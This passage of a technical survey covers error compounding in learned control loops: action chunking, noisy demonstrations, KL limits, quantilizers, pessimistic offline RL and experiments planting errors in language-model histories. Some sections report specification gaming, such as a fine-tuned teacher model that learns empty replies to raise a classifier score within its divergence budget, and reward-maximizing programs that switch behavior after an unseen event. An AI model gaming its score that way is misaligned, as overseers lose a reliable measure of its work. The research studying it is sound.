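Diffusion policies, which generate an action by gradually refining random noise, did better than ordinary behavior cloning and improved further when they committed to four or eight actions at a time. In *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) repeated the test with a similar system and 100 demonstrations. All their policies had a training error of at most one millionth, but those that reacted at every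 step could still diverge exponentially.

### Committing to several actions at once

In action chunking, the policy observes the state, chooses the next ℓ actions and carries them all out before it uses another observation. It does not react to errors during the chunk, so it cannot amplify them, and a stable system damps them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the policy's reaction at the start of a chunk makes an error ten times larger, and the system then shrinks it by 10% per step. After ℓ steps, the error is 10 × 0.9^ℓ times its original size, which is less than the original once ℓ reaches 22.

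Zhang and colleagues prove that long enough chunks remove the exponential growth. The total squared error of a run is then at most a constant times the squared error on the expert's states, with no dependence on T. The necessary length grows only with the logarithm of the constants that describe the policy and the system. Length here means the number of actions carried out, so the theorem does not cover a policy that predicts 16 actions but uses only the first.

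The theorem has two conditions. First, the chunk must contain the actions the policy would take in some model of the system that the policy keeps stable, even if that model is wrong. Zhang and colleagues did not enforce this in their experiments, and chunking still helped. The second and more important condition is that the real system must be stable on its own. Many robot arms nearly meet this condition because the policy only sets target positions, and a fast low-level controller moves the joints towards them. The strength of that controller's response also matters, and *Behavior Cloning Under PD Control* (2026) includes it in a theory of error growth. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot without such a controller, chunking made performance much worse.

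In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) give a competing explanation of why chunking works. They study systems that need not damp errors, but in which a change in the state or action changes the next state by at most the same amount. A one-step policy's error can then grow as 2^T over T steps, because at each step the old error carries over in full and the policy's reaction to it can add as much again. Chunks of k actions reduce this to (k + 1)^(T/k). For T = 100 and k = 10, the reduction is from about 10^30 to 3 × 10^10. But they prove the same bound for a policy that chooses a new action at every step from an observation k steps old. They therefore attribute the benefit to relying on older observations, which contain less accumulated error, rather than to making fewer decisions.

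In simulations by Lazzati and colleagues, delayed policies succeeded in 94% of attempts on a suite of 90 manipulation tasks, compared with 89% for chunking and 69% for one-step policies. On a harder task that involves hanging up a tool, delayed policies did much worse than chunking, so delay doesn't fully explain chunking's advantage over one-step policies. The researchers attribute the rest to chunking, which they say acts like an average over several predictors.

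In both explanations, quick reactions are the problem, which would surprise most control engineers. According to *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026), the best robot policies from reinforcement learning replan as fast as they can. Quick reactions probably don't harm these policies because reinforcement learning lets them practise on their own errors and learn how to react to them.

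### Policies that gamble between reactions

A policy can also escape the lower bound by choosing at random between very different actions. Simchowitz and colleagues illustrate this with a system in which the next x is either 1.1x + u or −1.1x + u (1.1 is an example value), and the learner doesn't know which. A smooth rule u = kx fails in one of the two cases for any k. If the policy instead tosses a coin at every step to choose between u = 1.1x and u = −1.1x, then half the time it cancels the error and x stays at zero from then on, and the other half the error grows by a factor of 2.2.

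After ten steps, the chance that any error remains is one in 1,024, but a surviving error is about 2,700 times its original size. The average error still grows by 10% per step. The gamble helps only when the penalty for a failed run is capped, so that a rare, very large error counts no more than an ordinary failure. A policy with memory can do better in this example by inferring the sign from the system's response to its first action.

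A diffusion policy could in principle learn such a gamble, since it can give high probability to several separate actions in the same state. Roboticists usually value this ability for copying experts who do a task in several ways, but here it would help even if the expert had only one way. However, the evidence is weak, and no one has proved that training a diffusion policy on demonstrations produces a useful gamble. Simchowitz and colleagues prove a lower bound that still grows exponentially for a broad class of smooth random policies, though it levels off much earlier. Lazzati and colleagues report that diffusion policies rarely show much of this multimodality in practice, so their success on real tasks probably has other causes.

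### Demonstrations that include deviations

The two-system proof works only because no demonstration near zero has x₁ ≠ 0. Even one such demonstration would reveal which way the expert pushes. Simchowitz and colleagues also prove that if the expert's states are spread smoothly enough over a region in every direction, the execution error of ordinary behavior cloning grows only linearly with T. This result requires the system to be stable under the expert, but not on its own. A smooth policy that agrees with the expert on average over such a region must also agree closely at nearby points, including those its own errors lead to.

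Skilled experts rarely produce such data, because they stay close to the best path. Zhang and colleagues therefore add noise while the expert acts:

1. The expert performs some demonstrations normally.
2. In the others, random noise perturbs each action on its way to the motors, and the expert corrects the results.
3. The recordings keep the action that the expert intended, without the noise.
4. The policy trains once on both kinds of demonstration.

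They prove that when half of the demonstrations are noisy, the total squared error is at most proportional to T/σ² times the squared error on the training mixture, where σ is the size of the noise. Unlike chunking, adding noise works for systems that are unstable on their own. The noise enters the system in the same way as the policy's errors, so it spreads the data most in the directions where errors grow fastest and doesn't have to explore every direction.

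The clean demonstrations are needed because noisy ones can contain almost no data from the best path. Suppose the expert moves to a target and stays there. If the noise has many dimensions, almost every noisy run ends up at a distance of about σ from the target. A policy could match the expert on all the noisy data and still act wrongly at the target.

In HalfCheetah, one round of noisy demonstrations did about as well as several rounds of DAgger. Noise that moved each motor command by about 0.4, on a scale from −1 to 1, improved the policy when the recordings kept the intended actions. When they kept the noisy actions instead, the policy performed extremely badly. The expert was another trained network, not a person. Noise might bother a person guiding a robot hand through a delicate task, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that uniform noise may not suit such work.

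### How typical the worst case is

The lower bound proves that some harmless-looking tasks cause exponential error, but not that a given robot's task is one of them. The 5% growth per step comes from the chosen matrices, and the construction needs demonstrations with no variation in the critical direction. Human demonstrations always vary a little, but may or may not vary enough. The amount matters because in the noise theorem, reducing σ from 0.1 to 0.01 makes the guarantee a hundred times weaker.

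The worst case also cannot occur when each action is a target position that the robot arm reaches almost exactly, because the next state then depends mostly on the latest command and very little on earlier error. Here, Lazzati and colleagues give a growth rate of T² for one-step policies and T²/k for chunks of k actions.

*Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (Goyal, 2026) reports the most direct measurements, on 12 simulated manipulation tasks. Goyal added a small error to one action, replayed the remaining actions unchanged and tracked the gap between the disturbed and undisturbed runs for 24 steps. When the fitted growth rate was clear, a state counted as unstable if that rate would at least double the gap over the 24 steps, and as stable if it would at least halve it. An error growing by 5% per step would roughly triple and so count as unstable.

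Depending on the task and the source of the states, 3 to 31% of states were unstable and at most 5.5% were stable. In most of the others, the error changed too slowly to qualify as either. At the median growth rates, the error would increase by 15 to 90% over the 24 steps. These results are far from the steady damping that the chunking theorem assumes. Errors weren't steadily damped when the policy replanned at every step either, since they clearly shrank in only 3 to 88 of the tested states per task.

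Errors also grew quickly in the first few steps and then levelled off, rather than growing at a steady exponential rate. As a result, in a simple lifting task, 70% of states looked unstable over 8 steps but only 21% over 24. However, Goyal disturbed each run only once. A real policy makes a new error at every step, and the measurements do not show how those errors add up.

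## What is guaranteed by staying close to the training data

Even if we can't tell whether a system will damp a model's errors, we can restrict the loop to inputs and actions for which there is plenty of data. This limits how far the loop can move from something we already trust, such as an older model or a set of recordings, but it doesn't make the model more accurate. Any guarantee is therefore only as good as the thing we trust.

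### Limits on divergence from a reference model

In reinforcement learning, a model tries out answers, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Developers who train language models this way usually penalize them for departing from a reference model. They usually measure the departure as the KL divergence between the new model and the reference, averaged over texts that the new model writes. This divergence adds up over the steps of a text, so if it averages d per step, it totals Td over T steps.

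By Pinsker's inequality, the source of Xu and colleagues' square-root limit, the probabilities of any event, such as a wrong final answer, differ between the two models by at most

√(Td / 2)

For 100 steps, the limit is again 0.22 when d = 0.001, but it is about 0.71 when d = 0.01. Once Td reaches 2, the limit is 1 and rules out nothing. At d = 0.01, this takes only 200 steps. These limits come from adding up d over all the steps and then applying the inequality. Applying the inequality to each step before adding would give 2.2 for 100 steps at d = 0.001, which is useless because it is above 1.

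Nobody can measure a model's divergence from the true process exactly, but software can estimate the divergence between two models during training and enforce a limit on it.

A change of 0.22 is still a poor guarantee against a disaster that the reference model causes once in a million runs. For such rare events we can do a sharper calculation. The cheapest way to raise an event's probability from p to P is to leave everything else in proportion, which costs a divergence of

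P ln(P/p) + (1 − P) ln((1 − P)/(1 − p))

A total KL divergence of 0.1 is then enough to raise the probability of the one-in-a-million disaster to 1.2%, and a total of 1 is enough to raise it to 9.5%. But any finite KL limit keeps events impossible if they are impossible under the reference model, which a direct limit on the change in any event's probability does not do. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues prove in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) that under such a direct limit, only the actions that maximize the score gain probability, even if the reference model is perfect.

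### When the reference is itself a learned model

Cohen and colleagues mainly argue that a model close to the reference need not be close to the people we trust, because the reference is usually only an imitation of them. Suppose a person never takes a certain action, and the imitator takes it once in 1,000 steps. By the measure used in training, the imitator is off by only 0.001 per step. A new model identical to the imitator has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the person, and it takes the action in about 10% of 100-step runs.

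This gets worse in situations the data don't cover. Cohen and colleagues analyze an idealized imitator that considers every possible program as an explanation of the person's behavior and gives shorter programs more weight. For any event that has never happened in the data, each program that fits the data has a counterpart that makes the same predictions until the event happens and then switches to maximizing the score. The imitator can't use the data to tell the two programs apart, just as the demonstrations in the two-system proof couldn't be used to tell system A from system B.

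If adding the switch to the original takes 20 extra bits to describe, the imitator has to give each resulting twin at least 2^(−20) of the original's weight. A model trained for a high score can then follow the twins with a total KL divergence from the imitator of about 14 nats (20 bits converted to natural-log units), however long the run continues. More data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that have never happened, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this increases the required divergence extremely slowly.

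No real model is such an imitator, so an experiment also tested the idea on a language model, Mixtral-8x7B. One copy, fine-tuned by reinforcement learning, played a teacher in a written conversation. An unmodified copy played the student and also served as the reference. The teacher's score depended on how positive a separate classifier rated the student's replies. Each conversation ran to 256 tokens, and the network's design kept the teacher's total divergence from the reference within a limit of 10 or 20 nats.

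With 20 nats of divergence from the reference model, the teacher learned to give empty replies. The student then did the same, and the classifier gave an empty reply a neutral score of 0.5. Most of the divergence came in the first few replies, because after a run of empty replies from both sides, the reference model also predicted empty replies. With 10 nats, the teacher did this only some of the time. GPT-3.5-turbo judged the original model's teaching better in 89% of comparisons with the 20-nat teacher and 85% with the 10-nat teacher.

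A budget of 10 nats is only 0.04 per token, but the total is five times the point at which Pinsker's inequality stops excluding anything, so the silence broke no guarantee. The experiment shows that ordinary training can find a bad strategy the limit permits. Cohen and colleagues advise developers to watch the total divergence instead of the divergence per token, and the results from longer conversations support this advice. At the same total budget, silence was about as frequent in long conversations as in short ones with 10 nats, and more frequent with 20. The evidence comes from six trained teachers, after the team discarded a seventh that had learned too little. It leaves open whether high-scoring strategies are usually simple, which the theorem requires.

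The proposed remedy is a pessimistic imitator. It keeps every explanation of the person's behavior that is still reasonably plausible and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If three explanations give an action 30%, 20% and 0%, the action gets 0%. The probabilities then add up to less than 1, and the imitator asks a person for help with the remaining probability. If the true explanation is among those kept, no action gets more probability than the person would give it, so any KL limit relative to the imitator also holds relative to the person. In theory, the need for help disappears over time. But nobody knows how to compute this imitator for a realistic model, and the proof assumes that one of the explanations is exactly right, as do the horizon-free results for behavior cloning.

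### Choosing at random from the best fraction

A KL limit restricts an average, so the probability of a rare event can still grow by a very large factor. Quantilizers cap the growth of each probability separately. Jessica Taylor proposed them at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes the method. A quantilizer ranks the possible actions by expected score and picks at random from the top fraction q of a reference distribution. This distribution could be the actions a person might take, weighted by how likely the person is to take them.

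With q = 0.1, each action in the top tenth becomes ten times as likely as before and the rest drop out. No probability rises by more than a factor of 1/q, so if costs are never negative,

expected cost(quantilizer) ≤ expected cost(reference) / q

The software doesn't need a description of the possible harms, which is useful when the score leaves out something important. Picking from the top fraction q also produces a KL divergence of ln(1/q), so we can compare the two methods at the same total divergence. The last two columns show the highest probability each method could give to an event that happens once in a million runs of the reference.

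| Total divergence | Matching q | Worst case under a KL limit | Worst case for a quantilizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 1.2% | 0.00011% |
| 1 | 0.37 | 9.5% | 0.00027% |
| 4.6 | 0.01 | 38% | 0.01% |
| 10 | 0.000045 | 76% | 2.2% |

The quantilizer loses this advantage if it is applied at every step. The probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so if each step's probability can grow by a factor of 1/q, the probability of a T-step sequence can grow by a factor of (1/q)^T.

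Suppose a reference policy chooses between a cautious and a bold action with equal probability at each of 20 steps, and disaster follows only if all 20 actions are bold, which happens about once in a million runs. If bold actions score higher, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 at every step always picks the bold action, and disaster is certain. A quantilizer with q = 0.5 applied once to complete 20-step sequences can at most double the risk, to about two in a million. To guarantee at most a tenfold increase in risk over 100 steps, a step-by-step quantilizer would need q = 0.977, which discards only the lowest-scoring 2.3% of the options at each step.

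For text, a program can get a similar guarantee by generating N complete answers from the reference model and keeping the one with the best score. Any particular answer has N chances to appear, so its probability rises by at most a factor of N, but a factor of 100 requires generating 100 complete answers.

When the environment responds to each action, the software can't fix a whole sequence of actions in advance, so it has to choose among policies. Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, tried this on three simulated tasks with deliberately misleading scores. In one, a one-legged hopping robot was supposed to move forward, but its score measured how far it leaned. Carey ranked human demonstrations by the misleading score and trained a policy to imitate the highest-scoring fraction.

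In all three tasks, these policies did better on the true measure than reinforcement learning on the misleading score. Compared with imitating all the demonstrations, they did much better only for the hopping robot at q = 0.01, and somewhat worse in the other two tasks. The theory gives a guarantee only for the third task, a pinball game, where quantilizing didn't beat imitation. Carey's policies may have fallen short partly because they only approximate a quantilizer. They were trained by behavior cloning, so they can drift like any other cloned policy, and the top 1% of the hopping data is about 38 demonstrations.

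The guaranteed limit is also a multiple of the expected harm from running the reference itself in the loop. If drift makes a reference model fail in 5% of its 100-step runs, q = 0.1 allows failure in up to 50%. MIRI acknowledges that much depends on the choice of reference, and that quantilizers do badly in repeated games and when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected scores.

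### Pessimistic planning in a learned simulator

So far the loop has only changed the probabilities of actions a reference might take. In offline reinforcement learning, developers have a fixed set of recordings and want a policy that does better than the people or programs recorded. One approach is to train a simulator on the recordings and then search for a policy that earns a high reward in the simulator.

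The search favors policies whose value the simulator overestimates. Suppose 10,000 plans are all worth 50 points. The simulator estimates the value of 9,900 of them to within a point, but the other 100 lead to unfamiliar states, where its errors are spread evenly between −20 and +20 points. A planner that picks the highest estimate will almost certainly choose one of those 100, with an estimate close to 70. The simulator's error on the chosen plan is then close to 20 points, even though its average error is small. *MOReL* (Kidambi et al., 2020) cites a result by Ross and Bagnell that a policy found this way can be arbitrarily far from the best one.

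Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, subtract a penalty from the reward wherever the simulator may be wrong. Their argument replaces simulated steps with real ones, one at a time, much as the DAgger proof swaps the expert for the learner. Let u be an upper limit on the error in the simulator's next-state probabilities for a given state and action, and let c be the most that the future can be worth. Each swap then changes the total reward by at most cu, discounted by a factor γ because it affects the next step. Therefore

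true return ≥ simulated return with reward − λu at each step, where λ = γc

The return is the total reward, with each later step counting γ times as much as the one before. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the return is at most 100 and λ is 99. Where the simulator's probabilities could be off by one percentage point, the penalty is 0.99, nearly the maximum reward for a step.

If the planner finds the policy with the highest penalized return, that policy's true return is at least

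true return(π) − 2λ × (total of u along π's simulated run)

for every other policy π. One such π is the policy that produced the recordings. The simulator should be accurate on its runs, so the planner's choice should do about as well or better. It can also leave the recorded data where the gain exceeds the penalty.

Kidambi and colleagues use a cutoff instead of a gradual penalty. A detector labels a state-action pair "known" only if the simulator's error there is guaranteed to be at most α. Any other pair sends the simulated run into a state called HALT, which gives the lowest possible reward forever. When rewards lie between −1 and 1, the simulated value of any policy can then exceed its real value by at most 2γα/(1 − γ)², plus a term for errors in the starting state. With γ = 0.99 and α = 0.001, the first term is about 20, while the highest possible return is 100. Pessimism keeps the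 planner away from unknown pairs, but small errors on known pairs can still add up, so the bound grows with the square of 1/(1 − γ), just as the bound for behavior cloning grows with the square of T.

The cutoff also keeps the method from finding any good policy that has to pass through unknown states. Kidambi and colleagues prove that in the worst case no method restricted to the recordings can do much better. Still, Yu and colleagues prefer the gradual penalty because it lets a policy take a few risky steps and then return to familiar states.

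These guarantees require u to be an upper limit on the error, even in states the recordings never reached. Yu and colleagues train several simulators that each predict a mean and a spread for the next state, and use the largest predicted spread as u. They say that this estimate has no theoretical guarantee, and they tune λ by hand. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a general text, says the penalty typically measures how much the simulators' predictions differ, which is closer to what the theory needs. But simulators trained on the same recordings can make the same wrong prediction, and whether a model can be used to identify its own unreliable outputs is a separate empirical question.

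The method did better with the penalty than without it on 11 of 12 standard combinations of simulated robot and data set. In a harder test, the recordings showed a robot running, and the new task was to jump while running. The best recorded run scored 1,809 points under the new reward, while planning averaged 2,971 without the penalty and 4,017 with it. This is good evidence that pessimism can allow useful departures from the data.

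In the twelfth combination, half the data came from a fully trained expert controlling the hopping robot. Plain behavior cloning scored 111.9, where 100 is expert level, while planning scored 56.0 without a penalty and only 23.7 with it. Given what the theorem leads one to expect, either the uncertainty estimate or the search for a policy must have failed badly. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) likewise reports that the method often fails to recover expert-level performance present in its data.

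Researchers still use this basic design. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) combines the penalty with a simulator trained on its own predictions, and applies the result to real robots. This training should reduce the simulator's drift, and the penalty guards against some of the drift that remains.

### Staying where the data are

Forbidding states and actions that are rare in the training data is not enough to keep later steps close to that data. *Lyapunov Density Models* (Kang, Gradu and colleagues, 2022) shows that an action can be common in the data and still lead to a state from which every continuation is rare.

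Suppose a policy may only take actions with a data density of at least 0.05, and it has two to choose from. Action 1 has a density of 0.3, but every path from it soon passes through a density of 0.001. Action 2 has a density of 0.1, and at least one path from it stays at 0.1 or above. The limit permits both actions, but a policy that takes action 1 will soon have no permitted action left.

Planning further ahead avoids this trap. But for any planning horizon, Kang and colleagues construct an example in which the trap lies just beyond that horizon, even with perfect knowledge of the dynamics and the data.

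Their solution borrows from control theory, where a Lyapunov function gives every state a number that a controller can always keep from rising. A Lyapunov density model gives each state and action the lowest density the system will have to pass through if it makes the best possible choices from then on. With densities written as negative logarithms, so that rare means high, the definition is

G(now) = max(−ln density now, lowest G available at the next step)

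Action 1 gets −ln 0.001 = 6.9 and action 2 gets −ln 0.1 = 2.3. The limit of 0.05 corresponds to 3.0, so it now excludes action 1. If G is within the limit at one step, some action at the next step keeps it there, and so on indefinitely.

The size of the region where a system can stay close to its training data depends on how people collected the data. Kang and colleagues give the example of a system that spirals outward unless a controller holds it back. If the recordings come from random actions centered on zero, the most common actions are small ones. These are too weak to stop the spiral, so the system can keep to common actions only within a tiny region. That region covers most of the area where the data is dense if the recordings come instead from a noisy controller that stabilizes the system. This agrees with Zhang and colleagues' argument for noisy demonstrations, since in both cases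 the recordings need to show how to correct a deviation.

In practice a network has to learn G from the same recordings, and its errors weaken the guarantee. To make the analysis work, Kang and colleagues usually discount the future by a factor of γ per step, which understates distant dangers. With γ = 0.99 and a limit of 0.1, the guaranteed density after 100 steps is only about 0.002, even if the network has learned the discounted G perfectly. They can drop the discount for systems that settle down after a known number of steps. They also assume that an action in a given state always has the same result.

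High density doesn't guarantee accuracy, as Kang and colleagues acknowledge. A model can be wrong about common states, for instance because it is too simple to represent them. The method also doesn't carry over directly to text. If the state is everything written so far, every long text is extremely rare, so a fixed density limit would soon rule them all out.

Someone also has to choose how strict the limit is. In tests with the hopping robot, a loose limit let the planner exploit the simulator's errors, and the robot fell over. The robot hopped to its target with a moderate limit and stood still with a strict one.

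## Experiments that plant errors in a language model's history

How far a loop drifts depends partly on how much worse the model gets once its input contains its own mistakes. Researchers can measure this directly in a language model because they can edit the text of its conversation history. They keep the task fixed, rewrite the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share of them is wrong, and measure accuracy at a later step. Any drop in accuracy after a long, error-free history is due to length, and any further drop after an equally long history with more errors is due to the errors.

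Observing unedited runs can't show whether late errors come from the length of the history or the mistakes in it, because late steps have both a longer history and more earlier mistakes. Runs also differ in difficulty, and a hard run would have many errors early and late even if the early ones did no harm.

### Exposure bias

Exposure bias is the mismatch that teacher forcing creates between training and use. The best-known early remedy is scheduled sampling, which feeds the model a mix of correct words and its own predictions during training. Bengio and colleagues used it to improve their image captions.

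This method is flawed because the target stays the same when the input changes. Suppose the training data consist of "good morning" and "thank you" in equal numbers. If the model begins with "thank" where the true text was "good morning", it still has to learn "morning" as the next word. Once all the inputs are the model's own words, the first word is unrelated to the target. Training then rewards the model for giving "morning" and "you" equal probability after either first word, so a quarter of its output would be "thank morning".

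It was also unclear how much harm exposure bias did. Schmidt (2019), in *Generalization in Generation*, objected that nobody had separated it from how well a model fits new text in general. He, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, tried to measure it by training a model on Wikipedia articles and having it continue a history of either real text or its own output. The BLEU scores of the two kinds of continuation were within 0.3% of each other, and the gap did not widen as the history grew from 20 to 60 words. Even after a history of shuffled words, the model returned to fairly normal prose.

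He et al. called this self-recovery. But text can score well on BLEU by resembling Wikipedia, even if it is false. In one of their samples, the model continued its own biography of an air vice marshal by writing that he flew Japanese Zero fighters in the weeks after the war. Models may recover factual accuracy less easily than style. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) describes research on "snowballing" hallucinations, which found that after a model states something false, its next words often agree with the error.

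### The running-sum test

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. In each turn the user names a word, and the model has to look up its number, add it to a running total and report only the new total. If the first two words are "alarm" (88) and "coach" (−31), the correct totals are 88 and 57.

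Almost all the models got the first turn right, and only the two smallest, with 4 billion parameters each, did noticeably worse. But even for Qwen3-32B, the best model in this part of the study, the share of runs without a mistake fell below half within 15 turns. A constant error rate would have to be at least 4.5% per turn to produce that result, but accuracy per turn actually fell as the runs went on. An answer scored as correct if the model had added the right number to its previous total, even when that total was wrong, so the decline didn't come from counting old mistakes again. The models also did almost perfectly when they only had to look up a number or only had to add two numbers, so the difficulty lay in keeping a total while doing both.

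Sinha and colleagues then replaced the models' answers with artificial ones in the same format and measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with no errors in the history, accuracy was lower than at turn 1, so length alone reduces it. Accuracy fell less in larger models, and Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, all with more than 200 billion parameters, were nearly perfect with an error-free history. But even these became less accurate as the share of planted errors rose. They called this self-conditioning, a language model's tendency to make more errors when its context (its input text) contains its own earlier errors. In their comparison, larger models were if anything more prone to it.

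One suggested explanation is that models make more errors after seeing planted ones because of the same ability that lets them learn a task from a few examples in the prompt. A history full of wrong totals gives the model many examples of wrong answers, and a model trained to predict likely text has some reason to continue the pattern. If this is right, we should not expect the problem to disappear as models get better at prediction.

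Planted errors did much less harm to thinking models, which developers train, usually by reinforcement learning, to write out their reasoning before each answer. Qwen3 models with thinking switched on were about as accurate at turn 100 after an entirely wrong history as after a clean one. Gemma3 models that were only prompted to reason step by step still got worse as the planted errors increased, although the histories in that test contained artificial reasoning as well as artificial answers.

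Sinha and colleagues tried three other remedies on the same task:

- **A short context window.** Deleting all but the most recent turns helped, and shorter windows helped more. This works here because the latest total is all the model needs from the past. It can't repair a total that is already wrong, since the words needed to recalculate it are gone too.
- **A prompt to self-verify.** They told models to check the previous total, and recalculate it if necessary, before each new addition. Gemma3 models improved in the early turns, but the checking filled up their context and they then collapsed sooner. Thinking Qwen3 models barely improved, and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes while checking.
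- **Majority voting.** Generating several answers and taking the most common one helped only slightly, even when it used as many tokens as step-by-step reasoning.

"The Illusion of Diminishing Returns" reports how many numbers a model could add in one turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 added 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120, while DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2 could not add more than six without writing out their reasoning. Newer models have since replaced all of these. The counts don't measure self-conditioning, because a model that answers once has no earlier answers in its history.

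### One wrong number in a ledger

Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, planted a single error in a model's history and tracked its effects. Qwen3-8B, with thinking turned off, received 400 ledger records one at a time. For each record, it had to state how many records it had processed so far, repeat the record's code, add two numbers, and flag the code if it had appeared before. Its answers stayed in the history. In 20 unedited runs, it made no counting errors in 8,000 steps, though it became worse at recognizing repeated codes in the second half.

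Around step 100, Serval raised the count in one of the model's answers by 10 and let the run continue to step 200. In all 20 runs, the count was still exactly 10 too high when Serval checked it 16 to 20 steps later. In a second set of 20 runs, Serval put a line stating the correct count before each later message. All 20 runs returned to the correct count within two steps.

The planted error persisted but did not produce new ones, because the model went on adding 1 correctly to a wrong number. In the equation from the worked illustration, error next = a × error now + d, this corresponds to a = 1 and d = 0. Self-conditioning in the running-sum test is more like the term k, where existing error makes the next step less accurate. The two problems can occur together, and an outside correction to the right value removes the carried-over error even if the old errors remain in the history.

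Text without any errors can also break the count. Serval inserted irrelevant prose and invented codes before each step, and the count went wrong in all 20 runs on each of two computers. The model's accuracy on the current record's code and sum hardly changed. A list of codes already seen, added to help the model, reduced errors in spotting repeats but also broke the count in all 20 runs. Anyone who adds reminders or search results to a model's context should therefore check what else they affect.

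Serval then combined the irrelevant text with different corrections, in runs of 200 steps:

| Added to the irrelevant text | Runs with a counting error |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 15 of 20 |
| Neutral text as long as the reminder | 19 of 20 |
| The exact count, before each message | 0 of 20 |

A single reminder just after the first error was much less reliable. Of the 14 runs that had such an error and enough steps left to judge the result, four stayed correct to the end, five recovered only temporarily and five never recovered. The correction seems to need repeating for as long as the disturbance continues.

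These results come from one small, compressed model doing a very easy task, adding 1. The software also had the right count at every step. In most real work, a person or program must first find the right value, which may be harder than getting the model to use it.

### The same error from the user or the model

Models may fail to correct an error because they can't recognize it, or because they don't check. Tsui separated these causes by placing the same mistake either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own answer, and letting the model continue. Tsui calls the share of accuracy lost when the mistake is in the model's answer instead of the user's message the "blind spot". For example, if a model reaches the right result in 80% of cases when the mistake is in the user's message and 28% when it is in the model's answer, the blind spot is 65%. The average for 14 models tested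 without thinking was 64.5%.

These models could often correct the mistake but did not do so in their own text. Tsui found that adding "Wait" after the mistake reduced the blind spot by 89%. The design can't show whether authorship itself matters, because moving the mistake into the user's message also makes the model begin a new reply after it.

Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data. In several collections of example answers used to train ordinary chat models, the typical answer contains no word such as "wait" or "however" that might introduce a correction. The typical example contains 30 such words in one collection of reasoning text and 170 in another. Reasoning texts are longer, so this comparison is weak evidence by itself, but an experiment also supports the explanation. Tsui trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 5,306 reasoning examples, nearly all unrelated to mathematics,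 and its blind spot on mostly mathematical tests shrank by 76%.

### Why thinking helps

Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations for why thinking models resisted the planted errors. Reinforcement learning rewards right answers, so it may weaken a model's tendency to continue a text in the most likely way. The models may also have resisted because the software deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so each turn's reasoning starts afresh. In the reasoning that Sinha and colleagues inspected, the models did not refer to their earlier totals. They didn't need them because they could work out the sum again from the user's words, which were still in the history.

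Reinforcement learning alone does not seem to be enough. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) planted three wrong answers to the same question in the history of Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model. The model then scored 40% on a test of reasoning about what other people believe and want. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised this to 48.5%, while reinforcement learning on histories with planted errors raised it to 69%. Tsui's model improved without any reinforcement learning. The successful cases all gave the model practice at continuing correctly after a mistake. Reinforcement learning on long reasoning also provides this practice, because the model's own attempts contain mistakes. However, Nam and colleagues caution that their training did not reliably improve repeated attempts when the errors were the model's own.

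Deleting old reasoning has less support. In *Computation, Not Memory*, Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) gave Qwen3-8B a set of files to move, some of them locked. The model received a message when a file's lock changed, but had to work out from the history whether the lock was now on or off. When it answered directly, 22.8% of its attempts to move or delete a file violated a lock. When it reasoned before each command, the figure was between 1.4% and 2.3%, whether or not the software kept its earlier reasoning. In episodes twice as long, keeping that reasoning lowered the figure from 4.6% to 1.7%.

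In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, Pai and Xian (2026) had the model gpt-oss-120b compute MD5, a standard digital fingerprint of a file, through 196 calls to simple tools. The model had to copy four long numbers correctly from one call to the next. With its earlier reasoning kept, it got the right result in 21 of 34 completed runs. Another 71 runs, some of them aborted during development, gave no result. When the software removed the earlier reasoning, the success rate fell sharply. Old reasoning can evidently carry information that the next step needs.

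Fresh reasoning at each step explains more of these results than the absence of old reasoning does, but it does not prevent every error. Mouseli and Moayedi also tested 75 cases in which the model had correctly noted that a file was unlocked and a later event then locked it. When Qwen3-8B answered directly, it still moved the file in 31 cases with the notes kept and in 10 after the software removed them. When it reasoned afresh with the notes kept, it moved the file in 21.

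Harder problems also weaken the protection. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave thinking models a wrong solution to the problem they were about to solve and told them to check it first. On 653 arithmetic puzzles, the accuracy of Qwen3-32B fell from 78% to 43%, although thinking models of the same family had ignored wrong totals in the running-sum test. Telling models that the solution was wrong did not generally restore their accuracy. On competition mathematics, GPT-5 lost at most about 6 percentage points and Gemini 3 Pro at most about 4. For each set of problems, the wrong solutions came from three of the tested models, so a model sometimes saw its own mistakes and sometimes another model's. The test resembles software asking a model to improve a failed draft, though it is not strictly self-conditioning. A model has little use for the draft if it can easily work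 out the answer itself, but on a hard problem it may borrow the draft's approach along with the mistake.

A model's chain of reasoning is also a history that can contain errors. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) took chains of reasoning that had led to right answers, changed one step to make it wrong, and had the model continue from there. In 45.3% of cases the model reached the right answer without openly correcting the error, and in 26.9% it openly corrected it. In the remaining 27.8%, the error led to a wrong answer. The formula (1 − e)^n would be too pessimistic here because it assumes that every error leads to a wrong answer.

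### From planted errors to real runs

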